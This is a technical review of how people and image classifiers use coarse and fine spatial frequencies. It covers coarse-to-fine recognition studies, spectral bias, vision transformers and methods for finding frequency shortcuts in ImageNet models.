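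The evidence for a reversed order is weaker than the table suggests. The landscape peaks were small, and mountain scenes accounted for most of the pattern. Neither the room task nor the landscape task alone showed a significant linear trend over time, and the two did not differ significantly in which frequencies people used at particular moments. The "fine" start of the landscape sequence, at 21 cycles per image, is also below the band of 28 to 56 cycles per image found with masking for objects in photographs. The experiment is good reason to doubt a universal coarse-to-fine order, but it does not establish a fine-to-coarse order for landscapes.

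The study also measured accuracy rather than speed. Earlier studies with the same photographs had linked frequencies of 1 to 5 cycles per image to fast recognition. Wiesmann and colleagues suggest that very low frequencies may help people recognise a scene quickly without making their answers more accurate.

Bertrand Pilon and Arguin list this study among those that support coarse-to-fine processing, but its results don't justify that. A better example from their list is an object-recognition experiment by Caplette, Wicker and Gosselin, which used the same kind of random sampling. Frequencies below 20 cycles per image were the most useful overall, and high frequencies became more useful as the exposure went on.

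With written words, Bertrand Pilon and Arguin found almost the opposite order. They randomly varied the strength of the filtered word relative to the surrounding noise during each 200-millisecond display, then calculated when a clearer view of the word had helped most. Readers made the most efficient use of the highest of the four frequency bands, centred on 9.6 cycles per degree, for the first 33 milliseconds. The most efficient band was 4.8 for the next 33 milliseconds and the lowest, 1.2, from 67 to 150 milliseconds.

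Each trial contained only one band, so the experiment shows when people can use each band by itself, not which one they would use first in an ordinary word. Efficiency also depended on how quickly the word's visibility fluctuated, in a pattern too complicated to describe as a simple order of bands. But an earlier study of brain responses by Winsler and colleagues points the same way. A brief preview of a word's high frequencies affected the response to the word in roughly the same way as a preview of the intact word, while a preview of its low frequencies produced none of the known effects of repeating a word.

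The claim about use therefore holds as a tendency for some scenes and objects, but not as a general rule.

### Earlier, or just stronger?

High frequencies have less contrast than low ones in natural images, and people respond more slowly to faint patterns than to strong ones. An apparent delay for high frequencies may therefore be due to their lower contrast rather than their spatial scale. In *Age-Related Differences in Spatial Frequency Processing during Scene Categorization*, for example, the low-pass scenes had an RMS contrast (the standard deviation of brightness) of 0.21, while the high-pass scenes had only 0.04.

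Oliva and Schyns mention this imbalance as a possible reason why the coarse scene dominates a hybrid at 30 milliseconds. It could also help explain the switch at 150 milliseconds, since a longer exposure improves sensitivity to high frequencies more than to low ones. On this explanation, the fine scene becomes easier to see with time, and viewers don't need a strategy of looking for the coarse one first.

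Researchers can remove the imbalance by giving the low-pass and high-pass pictures the same contrast. Perfetto, Wilder and Walther (2020) show in *Effects of Spatial Frequency Filtering Choices on the Perception of Filtered Images* that such choices can drastically change behavioural results, and they consider equal contrast critical for comparing frequencies.

Craddock and colleagues approximately matched contrast after filtering. Sixteen people saw photographs of single objects, filtered to keep only frequencies below about 0.9 or above about 4.7 cycles per degree. On some trials they judged whether the object was living, and on others they gave the grammatical gender of its German name, which generally required them to identify it first. They were faster and more accurate with the high frequencies in both tasks. Between 110 and 140 milliseconds after the picture appeared, scalp electrodes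 also recorded a larger response to the high frequencies.

Craddock and colleagues consider their results most compatible with a fixed order of processing, because the task did not change the effect of spatial frequency. But two tasks that both benefit from detail would give the same result without a fixed order. The size of a brain response also does not show when the signal arrived. The low-pass pictures contained only about 9 cycles across the image, so people may have answered slowly because they had little information, even if it arrived early.

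Brain imaging results are similar. In *Spatial frequency preferences of representations of indoor and natural scene categories* (2025), brain areas that specialise in scenes responded more strongly to high frequencies than to low ones once the pictures had equal contrast. The scene's category could be decoded about equally well from the responses to either band, whether or not the contrast had been equalised.

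People are more sensitive to some frequencies than to others, so equal contrast does not guarantee equal visibility. In the word experiment, Bertrand Pilon and Arguin came closer to equal visibility by adjusting the contrast of each band to equalise accuracy. Their highest and lowest bands needed almost the same contrast, so low contrast cannot explain why the highest was the most efficient at the start. But equalising contrast makes photographs less natural. Coarse structure is stronger in everyday scenes, and people may well register it first for that reason alone.

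*Fixation-related potentials during a virtual navigation task* (2025) offers some support for the idea that coarse information arrives earlier under more natural viewing. As people explored a virtual environment, low frequencies influenced an early brain response after their eyes landed on a new point, and high frequencies influenced a later one. But the early effect was significant in only one of the two statistical models.

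Eye movements may also contribute to the coarse-to-fine order. When the eyes jump to a new point, the image sweeps across the retina, which produces stronger changes at low frequencies than the slow drift that follows. *The visual system does not operate like a camera* (2025) defends an experiment that found coarse-to-fine dynamics after such jumps against Gur, who calls the approach untenable. If the defence is right, part of the order comes from how the eyes move, not from the speed of the two pathways. Experiments that flash a picture in front of a still eye would miss that part.

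It is therefore plausible that coarse information arrives before fine detail, and this fits the results with simple gratings. For photographs, the evidence does not clearly separate an effect of spatial scale from effects of contrast and eye movements.

### Does the coarse view guide the reading of detail?

The main evidence for guidance comes from brain recordings. Kauffmann and colleagues describe a study by Bar and colleagues that combined two types of brain imaging. Object pictures containing low frequencies activated the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes, 50 milliseconds before they activated the recognition areas in the temporal lobe. Pictures with only high frequencies did not activate the orbitofrontal cortex. A later analysis that Bar co-authored suggested that low frequencies changed the strength of feedback from the orbitofrontal cortex to the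 temporal lobe.

These results match the route that Bar proposed. But an early frontal response does not by itself show that the feedback helps people recognise the detail. The lack of response to high frequencies is also hard to interpret unless the high-frequency pictures had as much contrast as the others.

Peyrin and colleagues looked for the same mechanism with scenes. They showed participants a low-pass scene followed by a high-pass one, or the reverse, and asked whether both belonged to the same category. Frontal and temporo-parietal areas responded more to the low-pass scene when it came first, and visual areas at the back of the brain responded more to the high-pass scene when it came second. This pattern might reflect feedback from a coarse analysis, although here the feedback would reach early visual areas rather than the temporal lobe. However, because the experimenters imposed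 the order, the result cannot show that the brain would follow it when all frequencies arrive together, as in ordinary viewing.

One behavioural result goes against the special role of low frequencies. Kauffmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw a filtered scene as a reminder and then looked for a target in the intact version. Low-pass and high-pass reminders helped equally. They suggest that finding the target may have required fine detail, which would have favoured the high-pass reminders. Still, the result shows that a high-frequency view can also provide useful context, and guidance is the least well supported of the three claims.

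## Which spatial frequencies do image classifiers use, and why?

Researchers can run tests on a network that would be impossible with people, such as adding thousands of patterns to the same picture, retraining the network from scratch on filtered pictures, and inspecting its internal calculations. Between 2019 and 2021, three groups studied convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across a picture to detect local patterns. Their results were mixed, though later papers often cite them as evidence that models depend on fine detail that people can't see.

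### Adding one grating at a time

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, added a single grating to each test picture and recorded how often a network then gave the wrong label. Repeating this with many gratings produced a map of error rates by frequency and orientation. The altered picture was

X′ = X + r · v · U

where U is a grating scaled so that its squared pixel values add up to 1, v sets its strength, and r is randomly +1 or −1. They used v = 15.7 for ImageNet and v = 4 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs in ten categories, each only 32 pixels wide. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, such a grating swings about 0.10 above and below the original values in a 224-pixel picture and about 0.18 in a CIFAR-10 picture. People can see it, but they can still recognise the object.

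Networks with standard training were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, the most harmful gratings of this strength cut accuracy from 76% to below 30%, and some stronger ones (v = 24) cut it below 10%.

These results do not show a special reliance on fine detail. The ImageNet map only extends to 31 cycles per image horizontally and vertically, while the band people use for objects in photographs starts at 28, so most of the sensitivity on the map is to patterns coarser than that band. Every grating also had the same strength, so under the 1/f law the finer gratings were much stronger relative to the picture's own content at the same frequency.

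Yin and colleagues also trained new networks on filtered ImageNet pictures and tested them on pictures filtered in the same way. With a severe low-pass filter that left only blobs of colour, accuracy was above 30%, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 categories. With a severe high-pass filter that left detail nearly invisible to people, accuracy was about 50%. Both ends of the spectrum therefore contain enough information to recognise many objects. But these networks could learn only from the frequencies the filter left, so we can't tell from their accuracy which frequencies a network trained on unfiltered pictures uses.

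With a milder filter that passed only frequencies up to 22 cycles per image, horizontally and vertically, a network reached 71%, about five points below the ordinary network. A classifier can therefore do fairly well with almost none of the band that people use.

### Recognising pictures that look blank

Haohan Wang and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 pictures into low- and high-frequency versions at 12 cycles per image. They show eight pictures that a ResNet-18 network labelled correctly from the high-frequency versions alone, in which people can barely make anything out. The network mislabelled the low-frequency versions, which look almost identical to the originals.

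These examples are striking but not typical. In a blog article of the same title, Wang (2020) says that only about 600 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 show the effect. He also says he is not claiming that models tend to use high frequencies. He argues that training gives a model no reason to use only low frequencies, so it may learn a mixture of any frequencies that predict the label.

The "high" frequencies in this experiment are also not very fine. A 32-pixel picture holds at most 16 cycles across its width. If it spans 3 degrees of the visual field, 12 to 16 cycles per image is 4 to 5 cycles per degree, near the peak of human contrast sensitivity. The remainders look mostly black because their contrast is very low, not because their detail is too fine for the eye.

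To see which frequencies help networks learn rules that generalize, Haohan Wang and colleagues trained networks on only the low or only the high frequencies of images and tested them on ordinary pictures. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Cut-off (cycles per image) | Accuracy after training on frequencies below it | Accuracy after training on frequencies above it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
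| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

All the networks labelled at least 93% of their own training pictures correctly, so those trained on high frequencies had learned something that failed on ordinary pictures. The 50% that Yin and colleagues obtained from high frequencies does not necessarily contradict this, because their test pictures had gone through the same filter as their training pictures. Here, the test pictures contained strong coarse structure that the networks trained on high frequencies had never seen. The networks trained on low frequencies had an easier test, since a low-pass picture contains most of the energy of the original. The table shows that low frequencies transfer better to ordinary pictures, but high frequencies may still contain useful information.

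### Removing one band at a time

Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021), in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, objected that earlier researchers had chosen the border between low and high frequencies by intuition. They divided the frequency spectrum into rings, removed one ring at a time from the test images, and measured the loss of accuracy. They tested three families of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on four datasets: CIFAR-10, house numbers, faces, and ImageNet animals grouped into nine broad classes. They used five rings for the first two datasets, which had 32-pixel images, and ten for the other two, which had 160-pixel images.

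The results depended mostly on the images. Removing the third or fourth ring hurt performance most on CIFAR-10, while removing the second or third hurt it most on house numbers. For the animals and faces, the lower frequencies tended to matter most. Changing the network affected how much performance dropped but hardly affected which rings mattered, and making the network deeper had little effect. Abello and colleagues found no clear evidence for or against a high-frequency bias, and suggested that any bias would be better described as "mid-frequency".

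The way the spectrum is divided into rings affects the results. Abello and colleagues intended each ring to hold the same share of energy, but they define energy as a grating's amplitude rather than its amplitude squared. Under the 1/f law, this makes the rings roughly equal in width when measured in cycles. In the 160-pixel pictures, the lowest ring would then reach to about 10 cycles per image and cover around three octaves, while the second would cover about one octave and each ring above it less than one. Removing three octaves is likely to do a lot of damage. The differences between collections with the same picture size are more informative, although the rings also varied somewhat with each collection's spectrum.

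Lin, Gao and Sang (2022), in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, also concluded that convolutional networks use high frequencies much less than low and middle ones. So even the early evidence does not support the claim that these networks mainly use high frequencies.

### Transformers and large pretrained models

Many newer models are vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers, and repeatedly mix information between patches through a step called attention. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) tested transformers and convolutional networks on low-pass ImageNet pictures and reported that convolutional networks depend more on high-frequency texture than transformers do.

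But transformers also differ greatly from one another. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) compared four pretrained models in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*. CLIP and SigLIP learned to match pictures with text, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures without labels or text. The researchers left the models unchanged and trained a simple classifier on their outputs, using 16 pictures per class. All the pictures contained only frequencies of 32 cycles per image and above. The accuracies are averages over 11 collections of pictures.

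| Model | Accuracy on high frequencies alone | As a share of its accuracy on full pictures |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 56.1% | 65% |
| DINOv2 | 49.5% | 60% |
| SigLIP | 44.7% | 54% |
| CLIP | 36.7% | 49% |

Bensaid and colleagues conclude that models trained with text carry less fine detail. Patch size is an unlikely explanation, because the base-size CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv3 models in the paper all use patches 16 pixels wide. But the training images could explain part of the gap. The developers of DINOv2 selected web images that resembled those in several of the test collections, and DINOv3's training images were selected in a similar way. The test measures what a new classifier can extract from a model's output when only high frequencies are available, not how much the model relies on them in an ordinary photograph.

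Another approach measures which small changes to an image would most affect a model's answer. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) analyzes the gradient an attacker would follow to mislead each of four versions of CLIP. Middle and high frequencies contained 90.2% of the gradient's energy in the version with 32-pixel patches, 89.0% with 16-pixel and 89.3% with 14-pixel. The share rose to 94.8% when the 14-pixel version used images 336 pixels wide instead of the usual 224.

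Most gratings have middle or high frequencies. In a 224-pixel picture, the top two octaves contain about 94% of all gratings up to 112 cycles per image. A gradient spread evenly over every grating could therefore also give a share of about 90%, depending on where the "low" band ends, so that share may not reflect a strong preference. The small differences between patch sizes are more informative than the overall share.

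In an earlier paper, *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) used a related gradient measure and found that frequency sensitivity varied with the dataset, training method and architecture. Starting training with coarse structure can also change sensitivity. *FastDINOv2* (2025) compares this curriculum with ordinary DINOv2 training, using error maps like those of Yin and colleagues. The curriculum reduced errors most clearly at low-to-middle frequencies but made the model more vulnerable to some middle-to-high frequencies.

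A large model's spatial-frequency profile seems hard to change after pretraining. *HAFI-VLM* (2026) traced these profiles through the layers of CLIP, DINOv2 and a transformer trained on labelled images. The profiles differed markedly between the three models, and fine-tuning on a specific task barely altered them.

### What the architecture contributes

A convolution multiplies each pixel and its neighbours by the weights in a kernel and adds up the results. By the convolution theorem, every kernel therefore acts as a spatial frequency filter. With f in cycles per pixel, two three-pixel kernels show the contrast:

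- (¼, ½, ¼) multiplies a grating's amplitude by cos²(πf).
- (−¼, ½, −¼) multiplies it by sin²(πf).

In a 224-pixel image, the first kernel keeps 85% of the amplitude at 28 cycles per image, 50% at 56 and nothing at 112. The second keeps 15%, 50% and 100% at the same frequencies. Smoothly varying weights therefore suppress fine detail, while weights that alternate in sign emphasise it. Neither kernel isolates a band as narrow as one octave, because three pixels cover less than half a cycle at 28 cycles per image. Later layers can build narrower filters by combining the outputs of earlier ones.

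Convolution allows a network to use high frequencies but doesn't force it to, because the kernels are learned in training. Haohan Wang and colleagues found that networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations had smoother first-layer kernels. They point out that the link between smooth kernels and image frequencies is only clear in the first layer, because later kernels don't act directly on the image.

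Attention works differently. In each attention step, every patch receives a weighted average of information from all patches, with positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose that two neighbouring patches have the values 6 and 4, and that each gives a weight of 0.7 to itself and 0.3 to the other. The new values are

0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4 and 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.6.

The average is still 5, but the difference has shrunk from 2 to 0.8. In this sense, attention smooths the values, as Park and Kim also described in 2022. Transformers usually add the original values back after each attention step through a skip connection, which slows the smoothing but doesn't reverse it. Here, the results are 11.4 and 8.6, which differ by 28% of their average, compared with 16% after attention alone and 40% at the start.

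*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) gives a mathematical argument that this holds more generally. It concludes that deeper layers inevitably dilute high frequencies, although skip connections, parallel attention operations and the small networks between attention steps can all slow the loss. But *Spec$^2$R* (2026) reports that DeiT-III, a transformer trained on labelled pictures, gains high-frequency variation from layer to layer, while the self-supervised model DINO does not. Retraining the small networks between attention steps, along with the final classifier, removed much of this variation from DeiT-III. This suggests that these networks can add high frequencies as well as slow their loss.

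The frequencies in these two papers describe variation from patch to patch, not the spatial frequencies of the picture. A 224-pixel picture with 16-pixel patches becomes a grid of 14 × 14 patches, so variation across the grid can reach at most 7 cycles per image. A texture with 28 cycles per image completes two cycles inside each patch, and the model must encode it in that patch's list of numbers. If neighbouring patches all contain the same texture, averaging their lists preserves the information about it. Smoothing across patches therefore doesn't necessarily remove fine detail from the model's representation of the picture.

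Larger patches can lose detail as early as the first layer. In CLIP's ViT-B/32, a colour patch of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, which the first layer compresses into 768 numbers. In ViT-L/14, a patch of 14 × 14 pixels has 588 values and the first layer produces 1,024 numbers, so it doesn't have to discard anything.

In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) tested DINOv2 and both versions of CLIP. They divided the spectrum into 12 bands and trained a linear probe to predict, from a model's activations, how much of an image's energy lay in each band. After the first layer, the correlation between predicted and true values was about 0.4 to 0.6 for the coarsest band and 0.25 to 0.30 lower for the next. In every band, the predictions improved in the middle layers and worsened again at the output. This pattern appeared with both patch sizes.

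The method may partly explain the poor results after the first layer. Kitessa and Zhao averaged the first-layer outputs over all patches, which gives a linear function of the picture. Swapping the light and dark stripes of a grating reverses the linear signal but leaves the energy the same. A linear formula may therefore fail to read energy from the first layer even when that layer contains the information.

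### Spectral bias

During training, neural networks also tend to learn smooth functions before rapidly varying ones, which is called spectral bias. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Arpit and colleagues (2018) trained networks to reproduce a sum of sine waves. The networks fitted the lower-frequency waves first, whether all the waves had equal amplitude or the higher-frequency ones were stronger.

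The reason is easiest to see in a model whose outputs depend linearly on its weights. A very wide network behaves almost like this during training. Let eₜ be the list of errors on the training examples after t steps. Gradient descent changes the weights at each step in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest, which gives

eₜ₊₁ = (I − ηK) eₜ

where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate, and K is a matrix that describes how far correcting the output for one example also moves the output for another. An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors that K only rescales, by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. Each step multiplies the error along that pattern by 1 − ηλ, so after t steps the error is

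c(t) = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ c(0).

As long as ηλ is below 1, patterns with larger eigenvalues disappear faster.

For example, suppose a model starts with an output of 0 for two similar inputs whose target outputs are 3 and 1. Suppose also that K has 2.75 on its diagonal and 2.25 elsewhere, so correcting one output moves the other almost as far. One eigenvector moves both outputs together, with eigenvalue 2.75 + 2.25 = 5, and the other moves them apart, with eigenvalue 2.75 − 2.25 = 0.5. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the error in the average by 0.5 and the error in the difference by 0.95.

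After 10 steps, the error in the average has fallen to 0.1% of its starting value, but the error in the difference is still at 60%. The outputs are about 2.4 and 1.6, so the model has learned the average of 2 but less than half of the difference. The error in the average falls below 1% of its starting value after 7 steps, while the error in the difference takes 90 steps.

The average in this example corresponds to a function that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, and the difference to one that changes sharply between them. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) describes the general case, writing the error as a sum of eigenfunctions whose coefficients shrink at different rates. For shallow and extremely wide networks, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) gives a learning time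 proportional to the square of a function's frequency. A component that varies ten times as fast would then take about a hundred times as long to learn.

In *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021), a network trained on an artificial classification task first learned a smooth boundary between classes, then added finer wiggles over thousands of passes through the data. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found a similar tendency, called spectral bias, in modern image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions that varied faster overall but more slowly close to the examples of each class.

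### The frequency of a function is not the frequency of a picture

Spectral bias is about how fast a model's output changes as its input changes, while spatial frequency is about how fast brightness changes across a picture. Many papers blur the two. For example, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) note in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that people process low spatial frequencies first, then cite Rahaman and colleagues for the claim that networks learn to use frequencies in the same order. But Rahaman and colleagues' experiment with sine waves was about functions, not coarse and fine structure in pictures.

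Two simple functions show the difference. The first multiplies each pixel by the matching value of a grating with 100 cycles per image and adds up the results. Its output depends only on very fine detail, but is a linear function of the pixels and so about as smooth as a function can be. The second computes sin(1000m), where m is the image's average brightness from 0 to 1. It ignores all detail, but its output rises and falls about 160 times as the image brightens from black to white. Spectral bias favours the first function, although it uses a far higher spatial frequency.

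*Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) distinguishes the two as "image frequency" and "response frequency", but it also reports that networks often learn low frequencies before high ones in both senses. If so, the order in which they learn spatial frequencies needs its own explanation.

For natural photographs, the 1/f law is part of the explanation. If a linear classifier learns a weight for each grating, and the gratings vary independently, then the eigenvalue λ for a grating is its average power in the training pictures. In photographs, this power is about 64 times as large at 7 cycles per image as at 56, so the classifier learns to use the coarse grating much faster. Boosting the fine gratings enough before training would reverse the order. Lin and colleagues found evidence for this influence in real networks, where the distribution of energy in the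 training pictures mainly affected which frequencies the network learned first.

Batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales signals inside the network, may weaken the advantage of low frequencies. Haohan Wang and colleagues found that networks with batch normalisation used more high-frequency information. They suggest that rescaling makes faint high-frequency signals easier to pick up.

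Which frequencies a network uses also depends on the labels. Haohan Wang and colleagues trained the same network twice on CIFAR-10, once with the correct labels and once with the labels shuffled at random. After one pass through the data, the network with correct labels classified about 40% of the training pictures from frequencies up to 4 cycles per image. The network with shuffled labels barely learned to use those frequencies, even after 300 passes. Only the labels differed, so the strength of the low frequencies cannot fully explain why networks use them, and the low frequencies also have to help predict the label.

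### A class marked by one band

Photographs make it hard to tell whether networks prefer low frequencies or just follow the data, because low frequencies are both strong and useful. Shunxin Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, therefore generated artificial pictures in which they could choose the distinctive band. (For photographs, they instead search for the few frequencies that matter most to a model for each class, which they record in a dominant frequency map.)

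They divided the spectrum of a 32-pixel picture into four equally wide bands, from B1 (lowest) to B4 (highest), and made four datasets. A different band was distinctive in each one. For example, the dataset for B4 had these four classes:

| Class | Bands in its pictures | Extra pattern |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | B1, B2 and B3 | Eight fixed diagonal frequencies |
| C1 | B1, B2 and B3 | None |
| C2 | All four | None |
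| C3 | B4 only | None |

Each picture combined at least eight frequencies drawn at random from the bands of its class. Lower frequencies within those bands were more likely to be drawn, to imitate natural images. The diagonal frequencies in C0 did not appear in any other class.

Shunxin Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset and tracked its F1 score for every class during the first 500 training steps. The F1 score combines the share of a class's pictures the network identifies with the share of its answers for that class that are correct. The network learned C3 first in all four datasets, even when C3 contained only the highest band, and generally learned C0 next. If networks always learned low spatial frequencies first, this one should have learned C3 early in the B1 dataset and late in the B4 dataset.

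The network could have learned to answer "C3" whenever coarse structure was missing, rather than recognising the class from its high frequencies, because C3 was the only class in the B4 dataset without low or middle frequencies. A stricter test would give every class the same low frequencies and add a distinctive high-frequency pattern to only one. The experiment still shows that networks don't always learn classes with coarse structure before those with fine detail.

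Together with the results from Abello, Lin and Haohan Wang, this suggests that the spatial frequencies a classifier learns first depend on the data. In most photograph collections these are the low ones, because they are strong and help to tell the labelled objects apart. But if a class has unusually strong or weak fine detail, the network may learn to recognise it from that difference before it learns the object's shape.

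## What is a frequency shortcut, and how is one found?

A frequency shortcut is a small set of spatial frequencies that is enough on its own for a model to assign a class. Suppose a filter removes 95% of the frequencies from photographs of container ships, and a network still classifies them as container ships. The remaining 5% are then a candidate shortcut. It is harder to show that the network also depends on those frequencies when given the unfiltered photographs.

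A person can't spot such a set of frequencies in one place in the picture, as they could the source tag on the Pascal VOC horses. Nearly every photograph contains some of every frequency, and a class may differ from the others only in having slightly more of certain frequencies, on average over many pictures. Heatmaps help little because they show which pixels mattered, and every pixel carries all the frequencies.

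### Dominant frequency maps

In 2023, Wang and colleagues introduced a method for finding these sets in photographs. Their earlier method's results had depended heavily on the order in which it removed frequencies. They used ImageNet-10, which has ten ImageNet classes with 50 test pictures each.

They began by comparing the spectra of the classes. For each class c, they averaged the amplitude of every grating over all the pictures, and then compared this average with those of the other nine classes:

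D_c(u, v) = Σₖ sign(E_c(u, v) − Eₖ(u, v))

Here E_c(u, v) is the average amplitude for class c of the grating with u horizontal and v vertical cycles, and k runs over the other classes. The score is 9 if class c has the highest average amplitude at that frequency and −9 if it has the lowest. A tiny difference between two classes affects the score as much as a large one. Zebra pictures scored high across the middle and high frequencies, and a ResNet-18 learned to recognize zebras unusually early in training. Wang and colleagues warn against using the score to predict which class a network will learn first.

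Wang and colleagues next tested the network itself by removing a single frequency from the pictures of one class and recording how much the network's loss rose. The loss is a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. They repeated this for every frequency and ranked them by how much the loss rose. The top 5% formed the class's dominant frequency map, a mask that keeps those frequencies and deletes the rest. The spectrum of a 224 × 224-pixel picture has 50,176 positions, so the map keeps about 2,500.

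Finally, Wang and colleagues filtered the test pictures of all ten classes through the map and counted the network's answers. The true-positive rate is the share of the class's own pictures that the network still labels correctly. The false-positive rate is the share of pictures from the other nine classes that the network now assigns to this class. They diagnosed a shortcut when both rates were high.

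A high true-positive rate alone does not show that the network uses a shortcut, because the map might keep enough of a ship for the network to recognise it. In that case, the network should not classify an ox filtered through the same map as a ship. If it also classifies filtered oxen and frogs as "container ships", it is responding to a pattern that the map leaves in any picture.

A high false-positive rate is ambiguous too, because a network must choose a label even for a very strange image and may fall back on the same one each time. This would raise the true-positive and false-positive rates together. The gap between them shows how much information about the class remains after filtering, while the false-positive rate shows how often the remaining pattern triggers the label on images of other classes. Comparing the results with those from random masks of the same size would help distinguish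 a shortcut from a fallback label.

### Container ships and Siamese cats

With unfiltered pictures, ResNet-18 recognised 94% of the container ships and gave that label to 6 of the 450 other pictures. When the pictures were filtered through the container-ship map, it still recognised 27 of the 50 ships (54%), but it also labelled 85 of the other pictures as container ships (19%). Wang and colleagues describe this shortcut as texture-based. Container-ship pictures have more energy than pictures of other classes in gratings with horizontal and vertical stripes. A map that favours those gratings will leave horizontal and vertical lines in any picture, which probably explains many of the false positives.

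The clearest shape-based case comes from a ResNet-18 trained with stylised pictures, which replace the texture of objects to emphasise their shape. When pictures were filtered through its Siamese-cat map, the network recognised 49 of the 50 Siamese cats (98%) but also labelled 246 of the other 450 pictures as Siamese cats (55%). Photographs of Siamese cats have relatively strong low frequencies, and the network used them. A frequency shortcut therefore doesn't have to be a texture or consist of high frequencies.

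The table gives the true-positive rate followed by the false-positive rate for four classes. Each network has its own maps. AutoAugment and AugMix are common forms of data augmentation, which is training on altered copies of the pictures.

| Network | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat | Airliner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80% / 12% | 54% / 19% | 80% / 4% | 8% / 0% |
| ResNet-18 with AutoAugment | 26% / 1% | 18% / 6% | 22% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
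| ResNet-18 with AugMix | 16% / 1% | 88% / 24% | 34% / 3% | 8% / 1% |
| ResNet-18 with stylised pictures | 6% / 0% | 6% / 6% | 98% / 55% | 46% / 13% |
| ResNet-50 | 16% / 5% | 70% / 23% | 42% / 4% | 54% / 22% |
| VGG16 | 6% / 5% | 70% / 42% | 66% / 4% | 18% / 1% |

The diagnosis depends on the share of frequencies the maps keep, here 5%. When they kept 10%, the network trained with stylised pictures still recognised 88% of the Siamese cats, but its false-positive rate fell from 55% to 10%. When they kept only 1%, VGG16 appeared to have a shortcut for oxen, recognising 76% of them with a false-positive rate of 36%. The shortcut was much weaker at 5%, where those rates were 22% and 15%.

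Removing one frequency at a time also overlooks frequencies that can substitute for each other. They rank low even if removing them together would greatly reduce the model's performance.

### Searching a thousand classes

The 2023 method was too slow for the full ImageNet, because it repeats the removals separately for each class. Wang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that it would take 8,500 hours on one graphics processor to analyse a ResNet-18 with 1,000 classes. Their new method, hierarchical frequency shortcut search, took about 220 hours. It tests groups of frequencies together and works in six stages:

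1. Divide the spectrum into square patches, 56 × 56 positions in size at first.
2. Make many masks, each of which keeps a random 60% of the patches.
3. Filter a sample of training pictures through each mask and record the network's loss for every class.
4. Keep the masks with the lowest loss for each class, divide what they retain into smaller patches, and sample again.

The patches shrink to 28, 14, 8, 4 and finally 2 positions across. Each stage keeps 60% of what the previous one left, so the final map contains 0.6⁶ = 4.7% of the spectrum, close to the 5% of the older maps. One pass through the images gives the loss for all classes, which accounts for much of the reduction in computation. On ImageNet, the search tries 500 masks in each of the first three stages, 1,000 in each of the next two and 2,000 in the last.

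Testing frequencies in groups also found sets that the older method had missed. On ImageNet-10, a ResNet-18 correctly classified 88% of airliner images filtered with the new maps, compared with 8% of those filtered with the old ones. For oxen, the rates were 90% and 2%.

For the full ImageNet, Wang and colleagues say a class is subject to a shortcut if the network's true-positive rate on images filtered through the map exceeds a chosen threshold. They tested two convolutional networks and two transformers, one of which, CCT, is a compact design that starts with convolutions.

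| Threshold | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 343 classes | 421 | 520 | 781 |
| 50% | 22 | 33 | 54 | 142 |
| 70% | 7 | 5 | 7 | 34 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be correct 0.1% of the time, so even the lowest threshold is far above chance. Many classes keep some usable information in 5% of the spectrum, but only a few remain recognisable most of the time. The search may miss some strong shortcuts, and repeated runs agreed less on strong shortcuts than on weak ones. CCT and ResNet-50 both label about 80% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, so accuracy does not explain why CCT has so many more shortcut classes.

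The 2025 criterion leaves out the false-positive rate, which changes what counts as a shortcut. In 2023, the plain ResNet-18 recognised 80% of Siamese cats through their map and rarely gave that label to anything else, so the class was not listed as a shortcut. Under the 2025 criterion, the same result is a strong shortcut. Container ship, a leading example in 2023, falls below the 60% recognition now needed for a strong shortcut.

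### Shortcuts on new pictures

Wang and colleagues then tested the models on new data and found that they did better on the shortcut classes than on the remaining classes. This held for ImageNet-v2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original, and for ImageNet-C, which contains photographs degraded by noise, blur, simulated weather and similar effects. These pictures largely preserve texture, and most of the shortcuts the search found correspond to texture.

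The models no longer had this advantage on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of black-and-white drawings, where their accuracy on the two groups was similar. On ImageNet-R, a set of cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions of 200 classes, they did worse on the shortcut classes than on the others, although they had done better on them in ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. In one example, a network recognised a dugong in corrupted photographs but not in other renditions.

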